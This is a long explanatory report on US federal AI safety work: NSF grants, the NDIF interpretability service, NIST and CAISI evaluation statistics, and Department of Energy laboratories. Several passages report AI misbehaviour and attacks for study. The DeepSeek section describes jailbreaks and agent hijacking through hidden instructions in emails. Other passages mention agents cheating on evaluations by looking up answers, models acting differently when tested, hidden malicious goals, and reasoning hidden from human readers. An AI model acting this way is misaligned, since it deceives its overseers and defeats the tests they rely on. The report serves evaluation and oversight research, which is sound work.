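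NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme has since closed, and its web page is now labelled "Archived", with no reason given. The programme most likely reached its planned end, since the original call listed its duration as fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Its last four-year grants could run until 2028.

At the 2025 workshop, its researchers called for a further research programme on AI safety that would bring control and verification specialists together with people who build language models, study machine-learning theory or examine how people use AI. They argued that government should fund academics to do this work because companies give safety a lower priority when it is hard to profit from. Academics have an interest in this conclusion because they would receive the funding, but the economic argument for public research with late or widely shared benefits also supports it.

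A programme with two deadlines can attract researchers who already have suitable methods, as this one did, but it is a weak way to build a new field. A professor hoping to move into alignment from another subject would have had less than a year between the announcement and the final deadline to learn the field, find collaborators and write a proposal.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The largest models do not fit on most universities' computers, a practical problem for interpretability research that grants to individual groups do not solve. A model's weights usually take two bytes each, so Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory just to store them. That requires at least 11 of the 80-gigabyte processors that well-equipped laboratories use, and someone also has to write the software that splits the model between them.

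Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. More capable open-weight models were already available. Some researchers may have chosen small models because they are easier to understand, but findings from small models could miss anything that appears only in more capable ones.

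In 2024 NSF announced $9m for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models running for researchers to share. "Inference" here means running a trained model. The money also pays for a software library called NNsight and for a national training programme, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF runs on computers that belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

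A researcher who uses a commercial chatbot can see only the text that goes in and comes out. With NDIF, she can also read and change the activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a few lines of code set the values of three neurons to 10 in a middle layer of an 8-billion-weight version of Llama. The model then continues "The truth is the" with words such as "lie" instead of "truth".

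To run an experiment like this remotely, the researcher writes her code in PyTorch, the toolkit that most machine-learning researchers use. Before running anything, NNsight turns her code into a graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which values each operation needs. Some arrows take values out of the model's computation, and others put altered values back in. The software rejects any graph that contains a loop, because an edit cannot depend on a result that the edit will change. It then sends the graph to Illinois, where each machine that holds part of the model receives a copy. The machines carry out the researcher's operations between the model's own and return only the values she asked to save.

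This design lets several people use one running copy of a model at the same time without disturbing each other's work. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets its researchers examine large models remotely, but it runs whatever code a user writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. Running separate copies is more practical for a company with plenty of processors than for a public service.

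Sharing also saves time because NDIF already has the large models loaded. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-weight Llama took about six seconds to load and a third of a second to run an experiment, and larger models take proportionately longer to load. Across models of different sizes, the remote service ran the experiment itself faster than a local machine for models with about 3 billion weights or more. Researchers can write and debug an experiment with a small model on their own computer, then add a single setting to run it on a large one.

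### Activation patching, step by step

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed an experiment called activation patching, which applies to a language model the same copying test that researchers might use on a network that adds three numbers. They took their sentences from a standard collection in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The sentence and numbers in the example below are invented.

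A researcher gives the model the words "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The sensible next word is "Anna", and the researcher wants to know where in the network the model keeps track of this. She also needs the sentence "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave the bill to", which differs by one word and changes the answer to "Tom".

The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researcher measures the difference

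D = logit("Anna") − logit("Tom"),

which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose D is 3 for the first sentence, so that the model considers "Anna" about 20 times as likely as "Tom". For the second sentence D is −3, and the odds are reversed.

She runs the first sentence and saves the activations. She then runs the second sentence but, at one layer of the network and one word of the sentence, replaces the activations with the saved ones from the first. If D stays at −3, changing the activations at that point made no difference to the answer. If it rises to 1.5, the copied activations were enough to make the model favour "Anna" again. Researchers usually express the effect as a fraction of the full change:

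(D after patching − D second sentence) / (D first sentence − D second sentence) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

The patch has restored 75% of the difference between the two sentences.

She repeats this for every layer and every word. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and the sentence has 12 words and punctuation marks, so a complete map takes 1,512 runs. In the early layers, the patch will probably work best at the second mention of a name, the only place where the sentences differ. If it works best at the final word, "to", in later layers, she can conclude that the model moved the information from the name to that word somewhere in the layers between. NDIF can calculate D on the server and send back 1,512 numbers, which is much faster than sending the activations back and forth.

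Such a map shows where the model holds the information, but not what calculation it performs there. It therefore does not solve the problem that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found in their toy networks, where several different explanations passed the same tests. NDIF can let people without a company's hardware find out whether the problem is better or worse in large models.

### Who uses the service, and for what

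The service is free to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and anyone in the world can run the NNsight software on their own machines. The available models include Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The same page cites more than 100 universities and laboratories. NDIF also lists 32 papers that used its tools. That is a respectable number for a young service, though it does not separate papers that needed the shared computers from those that needed only the software.

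Much of the research is about how language models work in general. *NDIF*, a conference poster from Northeastern, highlights studies of how models represent concepts in several languages, how they process sentences and whether they can reason about people's beliefs. This work is foundational in that alignment researchers can build on it, but few would call it alignment research.

The service also has no access to closed models such as Claude and GPT. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and frontier models have advanced considerably since then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same system without giving away their weights, because users submit experiments instead of downloading the model. This seems technically possible, but a company would have to let outsiders read its model's activations, which may reveal trade secrets or help people get around its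 safeguards. NSF cannot force companies to do this.

NSF funds NDIF through a cooperative agreement, which involves the agency more closely than an ordinary grant does. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, lists the award as running from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF had committed $6.2m by August 2025, up from $1.6m at the start. Four years is enough to build a research tool and attract users, but a shared instrument is most valuable when researchers can count on it for longer, and NDIF will need new funding in 2028.

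### What open training data makes possible

NDIF's users can examine a finished model, but they usually cannot see the text it was trained on. NSF is also helping to pay for models whose training data is public. On 14 August 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, announced $75m from NSF and $77m from the chip company NVIDIA for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (Ai2, 2025). *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* (Peddie) describes the project as a five-year effort that will release complete weights and training data. Ai2 reported that the project's computers started work in 2026.

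The project is meant to give scientists better models for fields such as biology and materials research. It also helps alignment researchers, almost incidentally, because fully open training lets them run experiments that they could not run with open weights alone.

With the training data, for example, they can check whether a model has seen a test before. If a model scores 95% on a set of questions about harmful requests, it may have learned to recognise harm, or it may have seen the questions and answers during training. Someone with only the weights can look for indirect signs, such as the model completing a question from its first few words, while someone with the training data can search it for the questions. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, which introduced the institute's main language models in November 2025, emphasises this ability to trace a model back to its data.

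Researchers can also study how a model develops if its makers publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Activation patching on a finished model may show where it stores a piece of information. Repeating the experiment on 20 checkpoints would show when the model began storing the information there, and the training record would show what data it had been trained on at the time.

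Most usefully, researchers can retrain the model with one thing changed. Langosco and colleagues did this with their game player when they moved the coin. With a language model, researchers might remove all fiction about deceitful robots from the training text and see whether the new model behaves differently in honesty tests. Without the original data and training code, an outsider cannot isolate the effect of the change, because any replacement data would differ in many other ways.

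Retraining a large model costs far more than a university grant, so this kind of experiment needs small models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released five, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) compares them with Pythia, a similar family from 2023 that researchers have used to study how models memorise text and acquire new abilities. The biggest Llama on NDIF is 150 times as large as the largest of the five. A very small model may never develop the behaviours that worry alignment researchers most, such as noticing a test and acting differently, so for now researchers often have to choose between a model they can retrain and one capable enough to show those behaviours.

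### How much of NSF's AI budget this represents

NSF planned to spend $635.65m on AI in fiscal year 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its budget request for 2026. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came to about $10m a year, including the donors' money, or 1.6% of that total. NDIF's $9m is spread over four years, so it comes to less than 0.4% a year. The Ai2 project is larger, with $15m a year from NSF, but safety is not its purpose.

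These figures leave out safety research that NSF funds through its ordinary grants. For instance, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. The team used the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led programme that gives researchers computing time and has supported more than 600 teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The true share is therefore higher than 2%, though nobody has published a count. However, most of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems money went to robots and control.

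A single round of NSF's AI institutes, which are large university centres, costs at least five times as much as the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. In 2025 NSF announced $100m, some of it from Capital One and Intel, for five institutes and a hub that connects them with others. The institutes work on materials, molecules, classroom learning, the foundations of machine learning, and AI assistants. The institute for AI assistants, at Brown University, aims to make them safer as well as more effective. (It is called ARIA but is unrelated to the British research agency of the same name.) NSF also announced research on trustworthy AI as part of an earlier round of $140m for seven institutes.

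### Cuts and shifting priorities in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, NSF terminated more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, and the administration asked Congress to cut the agency's total budget for 2026 by more than half. AI was one of the few areas the administration wanted to protect. In the same request, NSF asked for $655.23m for AI, slightly more than in 2024. NSF now says it invests over $700m a year in AI.

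NDIF and the Ai2 project appear to have fared well despite the cuts. NSF was still adding money to NDIF's agreement in August 2025, when it launched the Ai2 project. NSF had chosen the researchers for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems before the cuts began. Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, wrote to researchers in an NSF newsletter about a "challenging fiscal environment" even as she announced the new awards.

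The request would also have changed who receives the AI money. AI funding for the computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, would have fallen 17%, from $342m to $285m. Funding would have risen from $20m to $50m for biology and from $2m to $24m for the geosciences. Biologists and geologists mostly use AI to study other things, whereas computer scientists are more likely to study how AI systems work and fail. NSF's list of foundational topics included explainability and robustness but not safety or alignment.

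A budget request is only a proposal to Congress, but it shows what the agency's leaders would choose under pressure. Researchers whose safety grants run out in 2026 and 2027 can still apply to NSF's general computing programmes, where they will compete with proposals from every other area of computer science. NSF has also joined DARPA and NIST in a research forum called AI Forge.

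## NIST and the measurement of AI systems

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, is not a regulator, but companies and other laboratories use the methods its scientists develop. In a letter about funding NIST's AI work, House members (2026) pointed to its century of experience as an impartial source of technical standards. Evaluation science would benefit from such a source because AI companies, their customers and their critics rarely agree on what a test has shown.

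### Why rival firms accept NIST's methods

NIST sells jars of peanut butter whose contents its chemists have measured very carefully. A food laboratory can analyse a jar and compare its results with NIST's to check whether its instruments are accurate. Two manufacturers can then disagree about whose product contains less fat without also disagreeing about how to measure fat.

Face recognition is a closer precedent for AI. NIST has tested companies' face recognition software since 2000, using photographs the companies have not seen. For a 2019 report, it examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Other algorithms showed much smaller differences, which suggested developers could reduce the problem.

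In July 2026 NIST began testing AI models in a similar way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data NIST keeps private, so they cannot have memorised the answers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first tests are for vision-language models, which work with both images and text.

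NIST can also lose this trust. In 2006 it published a standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. But NIST chose its main encryption standard, AES, through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world attacked 15 designs. People who distrust the American government still use the winning design, which was created by two Belgians.

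### From the US AI Safety Institute to US CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover all frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the testing.

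The institute survived the change of government. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that it narrowly avoided major cuts early in 2025. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The centre stayed at NIST and became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing (NIST, 2025).

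US CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the name was changed to match the government's new term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

The change of mission at NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) matters more than the change of name. The centre lists six duties. It develops guidelines and voluntary standards, tests commercial models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. It also coordinates testing with other departments, including the Department of Energy,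 whose laboratories have nuclear expertise, and represents American interests abroad against what it considers unnecessary regulation.

The centre has little money for its work. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at $10m, the same as in each of the two previous years. NIST as a whole has $1.85bn, of which $55m is for AI. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15m. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100m a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told him at a hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

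The centre's staff is also small. In March 2026 the centre was looking for more AI experts, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, called it a "tiny" division without a permanent leader.

### How far a test score can be wrong by chance

Suppose a model passes 180 of 300 tasks, or 60%. The evaluator usually wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, so she treats the 300 as a sample. If the tasks are independent of each other, the standard error of the score is

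√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 5.5 points. The model's true pass rate plausibly lies between 54.5% and 65.5%.

But people who write tests often produce tasks in families, such as ten questions about the same piece of software. A model that understands the software will tend to pass most of the ten, and a model that doesn't will tend to fail most of them. Suppose the 300 tasks come in 30 families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians multiply the variance by a "design effect",

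1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7,

where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation. The margin of error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 5.5 to about 10.7 points. The 300 tasks contain only as much information as 81 independent ones.

This could change a decision, for example if a government restricted every model whose true pass rate was above 50%. The first calculation would put this model clearly above 50%, but the second gives a range from 49.3% to 70.7%, so the true rate might be below 50%.

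Adding tasks to existing families may not help much. Expanding each of the 30 families to 100 tasks would give the evaluator 3,000 tasks and a margin of 9.7 points. Writing 81 new families of ten tasks instead would give her a margin of 5.5 points with only 1,110 tasks in total.

Real tests are often much smaller. In December 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. o1 solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +31 percentage points.

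Both models attempted the same challenges, so it is fairer to compare them one challenge at a time. The institutes reported that o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, so all four differences were in its favour. But if two equally good models differed on four challenges, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight. The test gives some reason to think that o1 was better at hacking, but only weak evidence of how much better.

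### What NIST has published about testing

Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed dealt with this kind of error. NIST has provided guidance in its AI 800 series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2, on which US CAISI invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft gives voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results.

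The response to the draft suggests that people outside NIST take it seriously. A civil society coalition's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raised the issue of AI agents' reliability, which an average score can conceal. For example, a model that always passes the same 60% of tasks gets the same average score as one that passes any given task six times out of ten, but users can learn which tasks to trust the first model with. By July, an international network of government AI institutes, which has its own guide to good practice (NAAIMES, 2026), was referring evaluators to the NIST document for advice on testing agents.

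AI 800-3, NIST's February 2026 report on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the tasks in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of tasks the benchmark is supposed to represent. Evaluators often report the first as though it were the second.

The difference affects how an evaluator should spend her budget. Suppose, ignoring the families, that half of the variation in results on the 300 tasks comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and half from luck on each attempt. One attempt per task gives a margin of 3.9 points for accuracy on these 300 tasks and 5.5 points for accuracy on tasks of this kind. With ten attempts per task, the first margin falls to 1.2 points but the second falls only to 4.1, because repeating the test reduces the effect of luck but does not show how the model would do on other tasks.

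To separate these sources of variation, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, a standard tool in medicine and education research. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance that a given AI model solves a given task, a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. With an ability of 1, a model has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 2. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. She can add another term for families of related tasks.

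NIST tried this approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. According to NIST's abstract, it also estimates how hard each task is, which helps evaluators see how a benchmark works. For example, if even the strongest models fail a task, the task may be very hard or its answer key may be wrong, and evaluators can check.

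The results depend on the assumptions behind them, and Executive Gov notes that analysts have to specify the statistical model correctly. Better statistics cannot remove the more basic difficulty that researchers rarely draw benchmark tasks at random from a defined population. They write the tasks they can think of, so it is unclear which wider set of tasks the results apply to. These methods also do not help when an AI model recognises a test and behaves differently.

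Two other projects go beyond benchmark scores. NIST's ARIA programme, which is unrelated to the British funding agency of the same name, combines several kinds of test into a single index. In its report on a pilot, NIST says it still has to work out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final number. A March 2026 report listed by NIST covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Five of the six people who wrote AI 800-3 also co-wrote this report, which appeared less than three weeks later, so NIST seems to be relying on a small group for this work.

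### The DeepSeek evaluation

US CAISI's best-known test compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

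The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the American models.

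A gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance, even with groups of related tasks. But its size depends heavily on which attack the testers choose. In January 2025, for example, the centre reported that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent built on an Anthropic model 11% of the time, while the best of its own new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. American companies train their models to resist common jailbreaks, so testing with a common jailbreak may make those models look more resistant than they are.

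Others criticised the framing. Eric Hartford, who builds open-weight models, complained that the evaluation suggested spying without documenting any backdoor or data theft. The report also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. These points don't make the measurements wrong, but they make them look less neutral than NIST's face recognition tests, which don't favour any country's software.

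### How much of the work concerns alignment

Very little of NIST's measurement work addresses alignment directly. None of the six duties of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation mentions alignment. AI 800-1, described in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), is about people who deliberately misuse a model, and the three benchmarks in AI 800-3 test knowledge and reasoning. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a partner of the centre, published DualChem, a benchmark of risks in chemistry, in October 2026. The DeepSeek evaluation was mostly about ability and security.

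There are a few exceptions. The duty to look for covert malicious behaviour in foreign models overlaps with alignment research on hidden goals, because testers need similar methods whether the developer planted the behaviour or training produced it by accident. US CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. An agent that looks up the answer to a problem it is supposed to solve scores well without doing what the tester intended, much like the CoinRun program.

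The statistical work is also useful for alignment, perhaps more than for anything else, because alignment researchers often look for rare behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. By a rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3/n for n runs, so the true rate of misconduct could still be 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario determines what the model does, the upper end is nearer 10%. A company could accurately report "no misconduct in 300 runs" in either case.

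### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

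The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold. The order requires the officials who design the process to consult NIST, but it does not require the NSA director to consult NIST about the decision. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, observed that this gave testing to the security agencies instead of the civilian office that had been doing it. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security.

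Statistical error matters most at a threshold, as the example with the 50% limit shows. Outside statisticians cannot check a classified benchmark, though the order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told US CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that this intensified the debate in Washington over who should assess such systems. In a letter from his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because open findings help other researchers. He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the two bodies to work together. The halt does not seem to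 have been complete, because NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

The system soon became less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. The think tank opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports Conner's main point, because a company that has seen a competitor have to withdraw its products for more than two weeks is not entirely free to refuse the government's requests.

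The administration finished its testing framework in August and kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October, pointed out that the public did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The same week, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A measurement institute needs to be independent of people who want a particular result, so informal reporting may do more lasting damage than the secrecy.

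### Bills that would create a regulator

Congress could settle these arrangements by law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none has passed.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |
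| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change US CAISI the most. The centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months.

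Other bills are more modest. The congress.wiki summary of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* describes a centre at NIST that would develop voluntary standards, and NIST would keep special authority to hire technical experts until 2035. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the existing centre in law and slightly increase its funding. It argues that this would protect the centre from political interference and help it attract staff.

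### Measurement research and urgent testing

Supporters of a larger testing role for NIST think it would help the science. They argue that NIST needs access to frontier models to study how to test them, and that companies have more reason to provide that access when the government needs an answer. They also think Congress is more likely to find $100m for national security than for research on statistical models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any serious oversight will need a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, and welcomes the June order for starting to build one.

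The opposite worry is that testing would displace research on measurement. A new model arrives every few weeks, and the government wants an answer within 30 days, while a better method for measuring misconduct may take years and has no deadline. When a handful of people do both jobs, they will usually put the testing first. Companies might also share less with a regulator that can block their products, and they would have a reason to contest any method that produced an unwelcome result.

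So far the evidence supports those who are worried. Publication has suffered since June, and Congress has not yet provided the money. More money would help with the shortage of people, but only if some of it were reserved for research. Putting the research in a separate institution is one way to reserve it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, sponsored by the Commerce Department, that would advance the science of AI alongside US CAISI.

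Secrecy in AI testing is a more manageable problem than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith". A hacking benchmark needs secret questions, to keep them out of training data and to avoid teaching attackers. But for more than two decades, NIST has kept its test photographs from face recognition companies while publishing its methods, error rates and the companies' names. The government could do much the same with AI models, withholding the questions but publishing how many there were, how they were related, and the margin of error.

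## The Department of Energy laboratories

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of the department. Most of the others, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, do open research in physics, energy, materials and computing. The laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers, and their weapons scientists have spent more than thirty years judging the reliability of weapons they cannot fully test. The computers and this experience would be useful in alignment research, but the department has mostly used AI to speed up other sciences.

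### How the laboratories work

At all but one of the laboratories, the government owns the site and equipment and pays a contractor to run them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects* names the laboratory's contractor as UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle. The contractor employs the scientists, so it can pay them more than civil-service pay scales allow. If the department changes contractors, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff stay.

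Outside scientists can apply for time on many of the machines, usually for free if they publish the results. Livermore reserves its largest computer, El Capitan, for classified work. It has 44,544 processors with 128 gigabytes of memory each, so seven of these processors could hold the 405-billion-weight Llama model. The Department of Energy is also adding computers built with AMD, NVIDIA and Oracle, but officials warned grant applicants in a slide presentation, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), that they expected demand for computing to exceed supply.

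### The case for doing alignment research there

Laboratory supercomputers let researchers train models as well as examine them. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 3.5 billion weights, which a group from universities and Livermore trained on 4,096 of the processors in Oak Ridge's Frontier. Few university groups could afford that much computing. The model was not built for safety research, and it makes safety harder in one respect, because it does some of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. A person who reads its written reasoning will therefore miss part of it.

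The weapons laboratories can also keep a model secure, because they have guarded buildings, computers with no connection to outside networks, and staff with security clearances. A researcher may want to train a capable model to sabotage its users and then test whether anyone can detect the sabotage, or to compare the internal workings of rival companies' newest models. Companies are unlikely to send the model weights for such work to a university.

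At least one company has trusted the laboratories with a valuable model. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would review the nuclear security uses and advise on safety. The agreement was meant to let scientists use the model in their work. To study its alignment, they would also need permission to read and change its activations or retrain copies of it.

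### Judging a weapon without exploding it

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, after more than a thousand tests. The laboratories have since had to judge by other means whether the remaining weapons would work. They take some apart each year to look for corrosion and cracks. They X-ray imploding mock weapons that contain another metal in place of the plutonium, and they check computer simulations against records of the old tests. To find out how plutonium ages, they added an isotope that decays faster, which did decades of damage to the metal in a few years.

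Every year the directors of the three laboratories write to the secretaries of energy and defence about the condition of the weapons and whether a test explosion is needed. Los Alamos and Livermore, which have competed since the 1950s, also review each other's assessments.

The scientists organise much of the evidence by comparing margins with uncertainties. In a two-stage weapon, for example, the first stage has to release enough energy to set off the second. They calculate

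confidence ratio = M / U = (expected energy − minimum energy needed) / uncertainty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage is expected to release 8 units but needs to release only 5, so the margin is 3. Ageing contributes an uncertainty of 1.6 units and simulation errors contribute 1.2. If the two are independent, they combine to √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is a comfortable 1.5. If both could shift the result in the same direction, it is safer to add them, which gives 2.8 and a ratio of 1.07. A ratio below 1 means the weapon might fail. The scientists can then run experiments to reduce the uncertainty or alter the weapon to widen the margin.

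The laboratories also have to show that a weapon will not go off by accident, which is closer to what alignment researchers want to show about AI. Since 1968, the standard has required the chance of this to be less than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Proving the first figure by testing would take three billion trials without a failure, by the usual rule of thumb.

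Engineers at Sandia therefore built the safety into a few simple parts. A "strong link" is a switch that blocks the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon cannot detonate without, chosen because it will fail in a fire before the strong link does. The engineers can burn and crush these parts repeatedly without testing a whole weapon. This is safety by design, one of the areas where Delaney and colleagues found few company papers.

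### Where the analogy fails

Weapons scientists have no new nuclear tests to learn from, but their warhead simulations rest on physics that has been checked for decades and on records of explosions from before 1992. Alignment researchers can run a language model a million times, but they have no equations that predict how it will behave in a situation unlike those they tried.

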